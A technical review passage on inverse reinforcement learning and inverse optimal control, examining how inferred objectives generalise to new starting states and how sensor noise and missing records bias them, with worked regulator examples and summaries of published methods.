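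Ovinnikov and colleagues tested their penalty on simulated walking robots by changing the physics, such as body mass, and training new policies from scratch on the frozen rewards. For a two-legged walker with altered mass, AIRL's reward produced a score of −3 without the penalty and 4,163 with it, compared with the expert's 3,565. For a one-legged hopper, the scores were 78 and 3,335. A simpler penalty, which only makes the reward smooth, reached 3,383 on the hopper, so the causal idea explains the improvement in some tasks but not in others. They also chose the strength of their penalty separately for each robot, which would be difficult without access to the true reward.

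Their definition of a spurious correlation includes one that misleads a policy when the starting states change. They also note that demonstrations may vary because they start from different distributions of states. But the routes in their grid experiment all begin and end in the same places, and the robot tests change the dynamics rather than the starting states, so the evidence about new starts is indirect. A new policy moves badly at first and visits states no expert showed, so a reward that can train one must give some guidance off the demonstrated paths. The penalty had no significant effect on the policies trained alongside the rewards, and its benefit appeared only in the new policies.

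### Later tests and what they vary

*FM-IRL* (2025), which builds its reward with a type of generative model, tested policies on a simulated hand that turns an object, with starting and goal states spread more widely than in the demonstrations. It reports that its own policy succeeded more than 95% of the time with up to 1.5 times the demonstrations' spread, while GAIL's success rate fell from about 91% to nearly 50% with only slightly more spread. Because the policies had already been learned, the test shows how well they handle unfamiliar starts and goals, but not whether their rewards could train a new policy under those conditions.

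Other experiments give the learner even more experience of the new setting during training. *TW-CRL* (2025) reports a maze experiment in which all demonstrations had the goal in one cell, but the goal could then appear in any cell during both training and testing. The proposed method's average return fell from 253 to 221, and GAIL's fell from 159 to 55. *ConTraIRL* (2026) tests unfamiliar combinations of dynamics and goals, but normally supplies a fifth of the states from one expert run in each combination. Neither experiment isolates the effect of changing the starting state.

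High success rates can also hide differences in behaviour. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compares direct imitation with reinforcement learning in navigation, using seen and unseen pairs of start and goal. On seen pairs, imitation scored about 96% on a measure that gives less credit for longer paths, 13% ahead of reinforcement learning. On unseen pairs, reinforcement learning reached the goal 96.75% of the time and did better than imitation on both success rate and the path-length measure, but its lead was smaller on the path-length measure.

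Uncertainty about the inferred reward can show which starting states to test. In a grid world from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the 95% confidence interval for the reward was narrowest in the most visited states and widest in rarely visited ones, such as the bottom left-hand corner. The learned policy still reproduced the optimal path. A run from that corner would test the reward much more strictly than another run along the path.

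### Why a few features can extrapolate

In the row of seven cells, the problem arose because each cell had its own reward. Suppose instead that the reward is −w x², with one unknown weight w. The feature −x² totals −14 over the expert's run, compared with an expected −39 for the random model. Training therefore raises w, so the reward rises towards the mark from both −3 and 3. Because the formula is symmetric, the demonstrations on one side also determine the reward on the other.

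A network has far more adjustable numbers. The networks Szot and colleagues used have a hidden layer of 128 units, which gives 513 adjustable numbers for a point on a plane, while the four demonstrations contain only 20 moves. Many settings fit those moves, and the training method determines which one is chosen. BC-IRL's bowl-shaped reward shows that this choice can turn out well, but the demonstrations do not guarantee it. BC-IRL also still settles on one compatible reward, which Lazzati and Metelli consider too optimistic. The units in these networks level off for large inputs, so the bowl must flatten out far enough from the training region, while −w x² keeps falling.

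A reward formula can give a wrong prediction with no sign of uncertainty. Suppose the expert dislikes cell −1 because of a puddle. No run from 3 to 0 will show this, so the one-weight reward will send a cart from −3 straight through the puddle. A network that had learned nothing about −1 would do no better, but its uncertainty might be visible. The choice of features therefore needs separate evidence, and *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (2025) treats it as a problem in its own right for inverse optimal control.

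Writing the reward as computer code is a possible middle way. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write candidate reward functions as programs, then use evolutionary search to improve them against expert trajectories. They report accurate rewards and strong policies on simulated robots, a grid world with instructions and tasks on an Android phone. Before training anything, a person can read such a program and see, for instance, whether it measures distance to the goal or lists particular positions. Only a distance measure would be much use from a new start.

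### Human movement

Many studies of human movement use a handful of features chosen from theories of how people move. The model of reaching in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (2021) is typical. With M time steps in a reach, a person minimises

(final position − target)² + (v × final velocity)² + (f × final force)² + r × (sum of squared control signals) / (M − 1).

The weight on the position error is 1, which leaves three unknowns, v, f and r. Once these are estimated, the formula can predict a reach from any starting posture to any target. But the human data covered only the horizontal part of reaches towards one target direction, to the right of centre. A good fit to these data supports the model for such movements, but other starts and directions remain untested.

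Tests of how well human movement can be predicted have tended to vary something other than the starting state. *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (2016) varied the partner. When people worked together in a shared space, a cost function learned from their reaches predicted motion better than hand-tuned costs. It also beat the baseline costs when a person worked with a robot, and predictions improved as the person got used to the robot. The study measured error with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one recording in time to match another before measuring the distance between them. A prediction with the right path at the wrong speed can therefore score well, though the wrong speed would matter for a robot trying to avoid the person's arm.

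In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018), three people held one end of a jointed object while a robot repeatedly changed its position. A quadratic cost function combined with limits on shoulder movement predicted their arm movements well, but each person needed a separate model. If an analyst fits a cost function to one person and tests it on another from a new posture, a failure could come from the change of person or the change of posture.

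Some recent work questions whether one fixed cost is enough even for a single kind of movement. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the concern that a fixed cost may miss much of the variability in how people reach. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the weights change during the movement. A single time-varying cost reconstructed reaches across all subjects and postures much more accurately than fixed weights did, mainly by balancing smooth acceleration against smooth changes in joint torque. The paper also warns that when prediction errors are large, many combinations of terms can fit equally badly, so the weights are weak evidence of what people optimise.

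Weights that change during a movement add adjustable numbers, which makes past movements easier to reconstruct whether or not the cost is right. A start on a recorded path is barely new when the weights are fixed and the horizon is unchanged, but it is a real test when the weights depend on the time since the movement began. Suppose a regulator's expert looks one step ahead and gives the position a weight of 1 on the first move and 3 on the second. From x = 1, the cart goes to 0.5 and then to 0.125. If a new run begins at 0.5, the first-move weight applies again, and the cart goes to 0.25 instead of 0.125.

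Driving offers much more data. Rawat and Rust say the Google Maps route model from the first section is, to their knowledge, the largest published real-world application of IRL. Its preferences cover traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, which also apply to roads that no recorded driver took. But the overall gain in route quality combines trips from well-covered origins with trips where the data were sparse, and only the sparse-data trips would test new starts.

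### Unseen prompts

Generating text with a language model is also a sequential decision problem. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the dynamics add that token to the text. The prompt is the starting state. An unseen prompt therefore changes the starting state but leaves the dynamics exactly the same, which is hard to arrange with a robot.

Testing on new prompts is also demanding, because every later state still contains the prompt, so a reply to a new prompt normally never passes through a state from the demonstrations. The cart could rejoin a recorded path, but here the prediction depends entirely on how the reward function treats unfamiliar text. How unfamiliar the text is depends on how the experimenter chooses the test prompts. If they are withheld at random from a large collection, the wording is new but the kinds of request are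 not, so success would not show that the reward function works for a different kind of request.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys the use of IRL on language models after their initial training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies a related problem, learning rewards from pairs of replies in which one is preferred. It compares explicit reward models, which add a scoring layer to a language model, with implicit ones, which derive the reward from the probabilities the language model gives to a reply. In its theoretical analysis, both kinds fit the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit model fails on tokens that never appeared in them, so fitting the training data is not enough to ensure that a reward model generalises.

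The simplest case has replies of one token and trains only the output layer. Let h be the model's internal representation of the prompt and let each token y have its own output vector u_y. The log-probability of y is u_y·h minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. In the difference between a preferred and a rejected reply, that term cancels:

log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻) = (u_{y⁺} − u_{y⁻})·h.

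Training on the pair changes only those two tokens' vectors, so a token outside the training pairs keeps its original vector, just as cell −3 kept its original reward. An explicit model applies one shared set of weights to a representation of the prompt and reply together. What it learns from familiar tokens can therefore carry over to new ones if the representation places good replies near one another. This result concerns new tokens in replies and rewards learned from preferences, so it does not establish how well a reward inferred from demonstrations works on unseen prompts.

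## What does observation noise do to the inferred objective?

Most of the experiments described so far used exact records of what the expert did. Real records come from sensors, and sensor errors can harm an inferred objective in two ways. They can make the estimate vary from one dataset to the next (scatter), which more data reduces. They can also make the estimate settle on a wrong value (bias), in which case more data only makes the analyst more confident in that value.

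### Two opposite biases in the regulator

Suppose the analyst records many runs of the regulator with q = 1. The starting positions vary around the mark with a standard deviation of 3, and each position reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The noise variance is therefore one ninth of the state variance. The expert knows its true position x and moves u = −0.618x, but the analyst has only the reading y = x + v, where v is the sensor error. Least squares on the first step of every run gives

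k̂ = −Σ u y / Σ y².

If the log contains the exact actions, the average of −u y approaches 0.618 × 9 = 5.56 as the runs accumulate, because the sensor error is unrelated to the action. The average of y² approaches 9 + 1 = 10. The estimate therefore approaches k̂ = 0.556, which implies q = 0.70. The noise makes the positions look more spread out than they were but doesn't change the recorded actions, so the expert seems to respond more weakly than it did.

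Many logs contain only positions, so the analyst has to reconstruct each action as the difference between two readings. The same sensor error then affects both the measured position and the reconstructed action. If a reading is too high, the cart seems too far from the mark, and its next move towards the mark seems too large. The reconstructed action is u + v₁ − v₀, where v₀ and v₁ are the errors in the two readings, so the average of −u y becomes 5.56 + 1 = 6.56. This gives k̂ = 0.656 and q = 1.25.

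| Record | Inferred k | Inferred q | Share of the distance left after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.618 | 1 | 0.056 |
| Noisy positions, exact actions | 0.556 | 0.70 | 0.087 |
| Noisy positions, actions from differences | 0.656 | 1.25 | 0.041 |

The last column applies to any new start. An analyst who infers q = 0.70 expects each step to leave 0.444 of the distance instead of 0.382, so after three steps the predicted cart is 57% further from the mark than the real one. As a share of the starting distance, though, the gap between the predicted and real positions shrinks from 0.062 after one step to 0.032 after three. If a robot acted on the wrong objective, its total cost under the true objective would be less than 1% above the minimum.

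With exact actions, the standard error of k̂ is about 0.185/√N for N runs. Ten runs give a standard error of about 0.06, roughly equal to the bias. A thousand runs reduce it to 0.006, and the analyst's confidence interval then excludes the true k. Recording each position several times works better than recording more runs. Averaging ten independent readings of each position cuts the noise variance to 0.1 and raises the inferred q to 0.96.

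Noise outside the position measurements can be less harmful. If the positions are exact and only the recorded actions have independent errors, those errors average out of Σ u x and cause scatter but no lasting bias. Jin and colleagues' experiment with shorter horizons used this kind of noise in its noisy condition. Noise in the system, such as a gust of wind that pushes the cart, doesn't bias k̂ either if the record is exact, because the expert sees and responds to the cart's new position.

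A held-out test can miss the bias if it uses the same sensor. Suppose the new starting positions have the same spread as the old ones, and the analyst predicts each first action from a noisy reading. The mean squared error is 0.344 with the biased gain and 0.382 with the true one. The biased gain predicts better because the least-squares fit is the best rule for predicting actions from noisy readings, which differs from the expert's rule. When the analyst knows the new starting positions exactly, only the biased gain produces errors.

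### Why fitting the optimality conditions fails

Besides biasing estimates of the expert's rule, as described above, noise causes errors in the methods from the first section that work directly with the equations for an optimal run, which are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions when the problem has constraints. Usually no objective makes noisy data satisfy these equations exactly, so many methods allow some violation and minimise its size. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, prove that two well-known methods of this type are inconsistent, meaning that their estimates converge to incorrect values as the amount of data grows.

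The regulator shows how this happens. Its condition for an optimal run was q x_t = u_t − u_{t−1}, which in terms of positions is

q x_t = x_{t+1} − 2x_t + x_{t−1}.

Put noisy readings in place of the positions and take the difference between the two sides. The true positions satisfy the equation at q = 1, so they contribute (q − 1)x_t to the difference, and the sensor errors contribute (q + 2)v_t − v_{t+1} − v_{t−1}. If V is the variance of x_t and σ² the noise variance, the expected squared violation is

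(q − 1)² V + σ² [ (q + 2)² + 2 ].

The first term is smallest at the true value, q = 1. But the noise term also depends on q and is smallest at q = −2, so minimising the sum pulls the estimate downwards:

q̂ = (V − 2σ²) / (V + σ²).

When the noise variance is one ninth of V, this gives 0.70. The error remains with more runs, because the average violation gets closer to its expected value, whose minimum is in the wrong place.

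The ratio of noise to signal rises during a run. In the example where starting positions have a spread of 3, the cart has covered 62% of its distance to the mark by step 1, which reduces the spread to 1.15. The earliest equation the analyst can write uses the position at step 1 and gives q̂ = −0.30, which would mean that the expert prefers to be away from the mark.

### Estimating the clean run as well

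Aswani and colleagues' remedy is to measure error in the data instead of in the equations. For each candidate objective θ, they look for exact decisions x_i that are optimal under θ and lie as close as possible to the recorded decisions y_i. They then choose the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖y_i − x_i‖², where every x_i is optimal under θ.

In the thermostat example, a person sets the air conditioning after seeing the outside temperature. The unknown parameters are the person's preferred difference from the outside temperature and how they weigh comfort against energy use. The method estimates these parameters together with the setting the person would have chosen without noise.

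For the regulator, suppose the analyst reads two positions, y₀ and y₁, and lets a = 1 − k be the share of the distance that each step leaves. The clean run must be x₀ followed by a x₀, for some unknown x₀. The best choice of x₀ leaves a squared distance of

(y₁ − a y₀)² / (1 + a²).

Without the denominator, this would be ordinary least squares on the readings, whose answer is a = 0.344. The sensor errors contribute 1 + a² to the expected value of the numerator, and dividing by 1 + a² turns this into a constant. The expected value of the whole expression is

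9 (a − 0.382)² / (1 + a²) + 1,

which is smallest at the true a. The noise no longer favours one objective over another.

This calculation assumes that both readings have the same noise variance. If one sensor is less accurate, its errors should get less weight. The regulator example also goes slightly beyond the problem that Aswani and colleagues set up. They assume that the external inputs, such as the outside temperature, are known exactly, while the example treats the regulator's input, its starting position, as noisy too.

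Consistency does not guarantee an accurate estimate from a single run. The best-fitting weight for the noisy record in the section on testing, q ≈ 0.81, came from this same method of choosing the closest exact run. Its error was due to scatter, which more runs would have reduced.

Aswani and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. Risk consistency means that, as the data grow, predictions become as good as the chosen form of objective allows, even if that form is wrong. Estimation consistency means that the estimated parameters approach their true values, which requires the form to be right and the objective to be identifiable. Risk consistency applies to inputs from the same distribution as the data, so it doesn't cover starting states drawn from a different one.

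The remedy requires more computation. The inverse problem can be solved in polynomial time without noise, but Aswani and colleagues prove that the noisy version is NP-hard even when the expert's problem is convex. One of their two algorithms searches over candidate parameter values and is practical for at most four or five parameters. The other smooths the data with a general statistical method, then fits the objective. They report that their approach was competitive with the inconsistent methods in tests on synthetic and real data.

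### Correcting averages instead of individual readings

A method that only needs averages can correct for noise without reconstructing every clean run. In the regulator with exact actions, the average of y² was 10 and the sensor's error variance was 1. An analyst who knows that variance can subtract it from the average to get 9, and the estimated gain is then 5.56/9 = 0.618, the true value. The correction depends on knowing the noise variance accurately. If the analyst believes the standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1, the same data give k̂ = 0.650 and q = 1.21.

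Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026) extend this idea to nonlinear systems in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations*. They note that earlier consistent methods for noisy observations were mostly limited to linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Their method still minimises a violation of the optimality conditions, but it estimates what that violation would have been with exact data.

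The violation is the extra cost of taking an action once and behaving optimally afterwards. If ℓ is the cost, V the least total cost from a state and α the discount factor, it is

ψ(x, u) = ℓ(x, u) + α E[V(x′)] − V(x).

It is never negative, and it is zero for the expert's own actions. For the regulator, without discounting, it works out as

ψ(x, u) = (1 + p)(u + k x)².

The average of ψ over the demonstrations depends only on the averages of x², xu and u². Independent errors in the recorded states and actions, with variances σ² and τ² respectively, add k²σ² + τ² to the average of (u + kx)². This addition varies with the candidate objective, through k, so uncorrected data bias the inferred objective. Subtracting σ² from the average of x² and τ² from the average of u² removes the addition.

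Wang and colleagues approximate ψ and V by polynomials, so their method needs averages of higher powers too. For example, if the noise is normally distributed, the average of y⁴ exceeds the average of x⁴ by 6σ² times the average of x², plus 3σ⁴. They also use the dynamics as a check, because the averages for one time step imply the averages for the next. A weighted least-squares fit combines this information with the corrected readings. A second optimisation then finds the cost parameters, with a constraint that rules out the zero cost. This optimisation is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

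The method requires the analyst to know the dynamics, the features that make up the cost and the distribution of the sensor errors, which could come from calibrating the sensor. The errors must be independent of the states and actions and have the same distribution at every step. The recorded steps must also cover every state that the expert visits with non-negligible probability from its usual starting distribution, and the guarantee does not apply to starts outside those states.

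Wang and colleagues prove that, as the data and the polynomial degrees grow, the average of ψ over the expert's behaviour tends to zero under the estimated cost. This means the expert becomes nearly optimal under that cost, but solving the control problem with it could still produce a different policy. The result is weaker than their conclusion that the estimated cost converges to the true one.

The first simulated test of the method used a linear system similar to a cart with momentum, with 256 runs per trial and noise of standard deviation 0.05 in both states and actions. The starting states had a standard deviation of about 0.3. With the three cost weights scaled to a vector of length 1, the errors in the two state weights over 100 trials had standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.012 and averages close to zero. The lack of visible bias is encouraging, but the experiment didn't include an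 uncorrected estimator for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

The other system was a heater with nonlinear heat loss. With 512 runs, the average error in the weights fell to about 0.02 at all three noise levels, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. More data stopped helping after that because polynomials of the chosen degree could not represent the problem more accurately. Raising the degree reduced the error when there was enough data. An estimate can therefore level off at a wrong value even when the method handles sensor noise correctly. The tests measured only errors in the weights, not the accuracy of predictions from new starting states.

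### Noise in the system and a test from a new start

The same group's 2025 method, which assumes that demonstrations can start anywhere, deals with a different kind of noise. Random disturbances affect the system, but the analyst records the resulting states and actions exactly. Wang and colleagues can therefore average ψ over the recorded data without a correction.

This earlier paper has the clearer guarantees. The estimated cost parameters converge to the true ones if the solution is unique up to scale. If there are several solutions, an additional step can still recover the expert's policy. It fits a policy, such as a neural network, by penalising both its distance from the recorded actions and its violation ψ under the estimated cost. The average squared difference from the expert's actions then tends to zero, provided that the network can represent the expert's policy. This guarantee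 covers the fitted policy over the demonstrated states, not a policy obtained by solving the control problem with a non-unique cost.

An experiment with an inverted pendulum tested a starting state outside the demonstrated range. The demonstrations began with angles and velocities between −2 and 2, and the test began at an angle of 3 with zero velocity. Two parameters of the demonstrated system were 5% larger than the analyst assumed, and small random disturbances affected its motion. A controller that minimised the inferred cost did better than a network trained to copy the expert's actions.

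Part of the controller's advantage over the network probably comes from using the pendulum's equations of motion. In these equations, an action's effect on velocity is proportional to the cosine of the angle, which is −0.99 at the test start but never below −0.42 at the training starts. The controller could calculate this effect, while the network had to extrapolate it. Wang and colleagues plotted a single test run, so the result is a useful demonstration but weak evidence of how often the method would succeed.

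### Noise and limits on the expert's actions

Small errors can also mislead when the expert's actions are limited. Suppose the regulator can move at most 0.3 per step. From x = 1, the expert moves −0.3, although it would have moved −0.618 without the limit. An analyst who ignores the limit computes k = 0.3 and q = 0.13, and so attributes the small move to indifference instead of the limit.

The KKT conditions can account for a limit on the expert's action by adding an unknown multiplier, which acts like a force holding the action at the limit. The multiplier must be zero when the action is strictly within the limit. With continuous sensor noise, the recorded action almost never lies exactly on the limit, so a method that applies this rule literally sets every multiplier to zero and behaves as if there were no limit.

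Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, replace the on-off rule with a gradual one. They turn the limit into a penalty in the objective and average that penalty over the possible sensor errors:

Ψ(μ, σ) = σ f(μ/σ) + μ F(μ/σ).

Here μ is how far the average recorded action exceeds the limit, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. f and F are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The slope of Ψ, which controls how strongly the limit enters the equations, is F(μ/σ). It is one half at the limit, close to one well beyond it, and 0.02 at two standard deviations inside it. The noise level determines how soft the limit is, so the analyst doesn't have to tune it.

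Rickenbach and colleagues compared three estimators on simulated systems. They ran ten trials per condition, each using ten noisy recordings of one run. The standard method applies the on-off rule. The truncated method also treats any reading beyond the limit as at the limit. The table gives the average root-mean-square error in the cost weights, whose true values lie between 3 and 10. Noise is given as a percentage of the average action.

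| System | Noise | Standard KKT | Truncated | Gradual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Mass on a spring | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5% | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Bicycle model of a car | 10% | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

The standard method's error on the pendulum appears to be almost entirely bias, since it was 8.60 at both noise levels, with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the ten trials. Truncation corrects readings beyond the limit, but not readings inside it when the true action was at the limit. This may explain why it helped with the spring but not the pendulum. On the bicycle model, the gradual method also tolerated uncertainty in the car's length. With errors of up to 5% in the length and 5% noise in the actions, its average error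 was 0.61, against 370.99 for the standard method.

Despite these results, the method has no consistency guarantee. Rickenbach and colleagues prove that, with exact data, their penalty gives the same objective as the standard equations. For noisy data, they acknowledge that a least-squares estimate is generally biased and rely on it performing well when the noise is small. They chose not to estimate the clean runs together with the objective, because limits on the actions turn that into a type of optimisation problem that is difficult for most solvers. Each system had a single fixed starting state, so the experiments don't show whether the exact-data guarantee extends to other starts or how much an error of 0.5 in a weight would matter there.

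### Robots and learned rewards

The correction by Wang and colleagues requires a known noise distribution, but a robot's camera may misclassify objects in ways that nobody has measured. Saurabh Arora, Prashant Doshi and Bikramjit Banerjee (2022) address this problem in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*. Their method, RIMEO, learns a maximum-entropy model of how the sensor's readings depend on features of what it observes, then uses that model to infer the reward. They tested it on a robot arm that learned to sort vegetables from a human demonstration, and on a robot that had to slip past two patrolling robots. RIMEO learned more accurate policies than a method that did not learn the sensor's errors, but this comparison did not test predictions from held-out starting states.

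*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Yiqing Xu, Wei Gao and David Hsu, concerns noise in the system. The method learns a cost that depends only on the state, and it does so by matching short stretches of the expert's trajectory in turn instead of whole runs at once. It aims to cope with imperfect demonstrations and with random errors in how the system carries out its controls. Success there doesn't show that a method can handle a faulty sensor.

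Noise also causes a problem for adversarial methods such as AIRL, because their classifier compares noisy recordings of the expert with exact states from a simulated policy. Suppose the regulator's expert rests exactly on the mark while the sensor reports positions scattered around it. A policy that also rests on the mark produces no scatter in the simulator, so the classifier can tell the two apart, and the learned reward favours small movements that the expert never made. Adding simulated sensor noise to the policy's states before classifying them would remove this difference, but only if the analyst has a good model of the noise.

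## What can be recovered when parts of the record are missing?

Losing a few readings need not affect the result if the remaining ones are exact. Suppose the regulator's log has the cart at position 1 at step 0, no reading at step 1, and position 0.146 at step 2. Each step leaves the same fraction a = 1 − k of the distance to the mark, so a² = 0.146. The positive root gives a = 0.382 and k = 0.618, the same as the complete record. The negative root can be ruled out because the cart would jump past the mark on every step, which no cost with q > 0 produces.

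The analyst needs to know how long the gap lasted. If the log lists the two positions one after the other and the analyst treats them as consecutive steps, a is 0.146 and q comes out as 5 instead of 1.

Missing readings do more harm when the remaining readings contain errors. Suppose the starting position is exact and any later reading may be off by up to 0.02. A reading at step 1 puts k between 0.598 and 0.638. If the first reading comes at step 2, the range widens slightly, to between 0.593 and 0.645. By step 5, the cart is only 0.008 from the mark, which is less than the possible error. A first reading at that step is nearly useless because any k from 0.51 to 1 fits it.

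In general, an error of δ in the reading at step n shifts the estimate of a by about

δ / (n aⁿ⁻¹).

For this expert, the denominator falls from 1 at step 1 to 0.76 at step 2 and 0.11 at step 5. An expert with q = 0.01 moves much more slowly, with a = 0.905, and its denominator rises to 4.1 at step 10. A single reading at step 10 therefore determines k about four times as precisely as one at step 1, so losing the readings in between does little harm.

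This is also why an early gap does more damage than a late one when q = 1. An analyst who loses steps 0 to 2 has only readings near 0.056 and 0.021 left, each off by up to 0.02, so their ratio could be anything from 0.02 to 1.16.

### How much of a run is enough?

Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, ask when a segment of a run is enough to determine the objective. The objective is to minimise a weighted sum of known features. The segment is an unbroken stretch of states and actions from within a longer optimal run, with everything before and after it missing.

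When only a segment of an optimal run is recorded, the missing earlier part does no harm, because the rest of the run is still optimal from the state where the segment begins. The missing later part does matter, because the last recorded actions were partly preparation for it. Jin, Kulić and colleagues represent this later part by the costate at the end of the segment, a vector that measures how much the cost of the rest of the run would change if each state component shifted slightly. This adds only one unknown per state component, however long the missing part is.

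In the regulator, let the cost be q x² + r u² with both weights unknown. The segment has two steps, a move of −0.618 to 0.382 and a move of −0.236 to 0.146. Writing μ for half the costate, the optimality conditions are

0.528 q − 0.618 r + μ = 0

0.146 q − 0.236 r + μ = 0.

The coefficient 0.528 is 0.382 + 0.146, because changing the first move shifts both later positions. Subtracting one equation from the other gives q = r, which is correct. Leaving out μ, as if the run had ended with the segment, would give q/r = 1.17 from the first equation and 1.62 from the second.

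The recovery matrix contains the coefficients of these equations, with one row for each component of each recorded action and one column for each unknown. With F features and n state components, it has F + n columns. The weights are determined up to scale when the matrix has rank F + n − 1, because all solutions are then multiples of one another. The regulator requires rank 2, which takes two steps to reach. A cart resting on its mark produces the row (0, 0, 1) at every step, so the rank stays at 1 however long the recording lasts.

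The rank also helps diagnose other problems. If two different sets of weights explain the run, the rank never reaches F + n − 1, and recording more of the same run won't help. If the list omits a feature the expert cares about, the rank is likely to reach F + n, which leaves only the zero solution. Unnecessary features receive a weight of zero, but each one raises the required rank by one.

With noisy data, the rank is almost never exactly right. The algorithm therefore looks at the two smallest singular values of the matrix, which measure how nearly the equations hold in the two best-fitting directions. It works as follows:

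1. Start with one state-action pair and compute the matrix.
2. Add the next pair and update the matrix.
3. Stop when there are more rows than columns and the second-smallest singular value is at least, say, 100 times the smallest.
4. Choose the weights and costate that come closest to satisfying the equations, with the weights summing to 1.

Jin, Kulić and colleagues first compared the recovery matrix with standard methods, which ignore what happens after the observed segment. They used exact data from a linear system with two state components and 100 steps. The standard methods needed about 25 steps of data when the segment began at step 1 and 60 when it began at step 3. When it began at step 6 or later, they returned wrong weights until the record reached the end of the run. The recovery matrix needed about 20 steps wherever the segment began. By step 54, the system was almost at rest and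 even rounding errors slightly disturbed the estimate, so noise from a real sensor would probably have made such late segments useless.

The main test used a simulated two-joint arm moving between two poses in 2,000 steps. The true cost function was 0.6 times the squared torque at one joint plus 0.4 times the squared torque at the other. Jin, Kulić and colleagues added noise to the recorded motion, computed the torques from it, and ran the algorithm from nearly every possible starting point in the recording.

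| Candidate features | Noise (standard deviation) | Average segment length | Average relative error in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00001 | 65 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 101 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 289 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 244 | 0.0022 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 414 | 0.0032 |

With two features and four state components, three steps could in principle be enough, so almost all of the extra steps are there to average out noise. The error is lowest at the highest noise level because the stopping rule requires much more data there. The errors are small, but so was the noise. For a joint angle in radians, 0.001 is less than a tenth of a degree. The method minimises violations of the optimality equations, which the previous section showed to be biased under noise, so larger noise could cause bias that more data would not remove. The candidate list always included both true features, and the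 test measured only the weights, not predictions from new starts.

Each row of the recovery matrix requires a complete step. The regulator record with positions 1 and 0.146 on either side of a gap has no complete steps, so its matrix has no rows. Taking the square root still gave k because that method uses the expert's policy to connect the two positions.

### Three treatments for Markov decision processes

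When parts of a run are missing in a Markov decision process, an analyst can use only the connected pieces, fill the gaps with likely completions, or sum over every possible path through the gaps.

Suppose drivers cross a river by a tunnel or a bridge. Out of 100 trips, 70 use the tunnel, so under the maximum-entropy model with σ = 1 the tunnel's reward exceeds the bridge's by ln(70/30) = 0.85. The satellite signal then fails at random during 70 of the trips, leaving 21 recorded tunnel crossings and 9 bridge crossings. The odds are still the same as 70 to 30, so the estimate has more scatter but no bias.

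Leaving out the gaps can still lose a whole feature. Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (2016), point out that if a feature occurs only in hidden states, ignoring those states leaves its gradient at zero. Training then never learns its weight. Their alternative, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between two steps:

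- **E-step.** For each run, list the possible completions of the gap, weight each by its probability under the current reward, and compute the average feature totals.
- **M-step.** Fit a maximum-entropy reward to those totals as if they came from complete data.

In the river example, if we start by guessing that 50% of crossings use the tunnel, we assign 35 of the 70 missing crossings to it. The new estimate is (21 + 35)/100 = 56%. The next round gives 60%, and the estimates approach 70%. In larger problems, EM can stop at a local optimum, so Bogert, Lin and colleagues restart it from several initial weights and keep the solution with the highest entropy.

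Bogert, Lin and colleagues also applied EM to information that the sensors never record. People sorted balls into bins, and the soft clay balls needed a gentle grip. The cameras couldn't measure grip force, but the record included how long each action took, and gentle grabs usually took longer. They report that a robot arm learned from these data to handle the clay balls gently.

EM can be slow because it considers many ways to fill in the missing data in every round. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) presents a version that processes demonstrations as they arrive. It starts each session from the previous weights and averages the new feature totals with the old ones. In the test, a simulated robot watched two guards patrol a hallway, then tried to reach a target cell without being seen. The incremental version learned about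 as accurately as ordinary EM and up to four times as fast. With a full view of the patrol, it got the robot to the target in about 65% of runs, while ordinary EM never exceeded 40%. When the robot could see little of the patrol, ordinary EM ran out of time in more than half the runs, so computing time was an obstacle as well as the missing information.

Arora and colleagues also bound how far the learned weights' log-likelihood can fall below that of the true weights. With K features, gaps in the record add 2Kε to this bound, where ε is the error from sampling the completions. With six features and a discount factor of 0.9, keeping ε within 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 27,000 samples. But the bound applies to the likelihood of the visible parts of the runs, so it doesn't guarantee the right reward in hidden states. Also, because the samples are drawn from the current estimate of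 the expert's behaviour, taking more of them reduces the scatter but doesn't correct errors in that estimate.

### Summing over every path

Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, avoid sampling completions. They first solve a system of linear equations for the maximum-entropy policy. Let P(s′ → s) be the probability that an expert in state s′ moves next to state s, and let u be the last state recorded before the gap. A second linear system,

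π(s) = Σ P(s′ → s) π(s′) for every s other than u, with π(u) = 1,

adds up the probabilities of all paths from u to s. If v is the first state recorded after the gap, π(v) takes the place of the missing steps in the likelihood. All gaps in runs with the same destination share one system, so the number of systems doesn't grow with the number of gaps.

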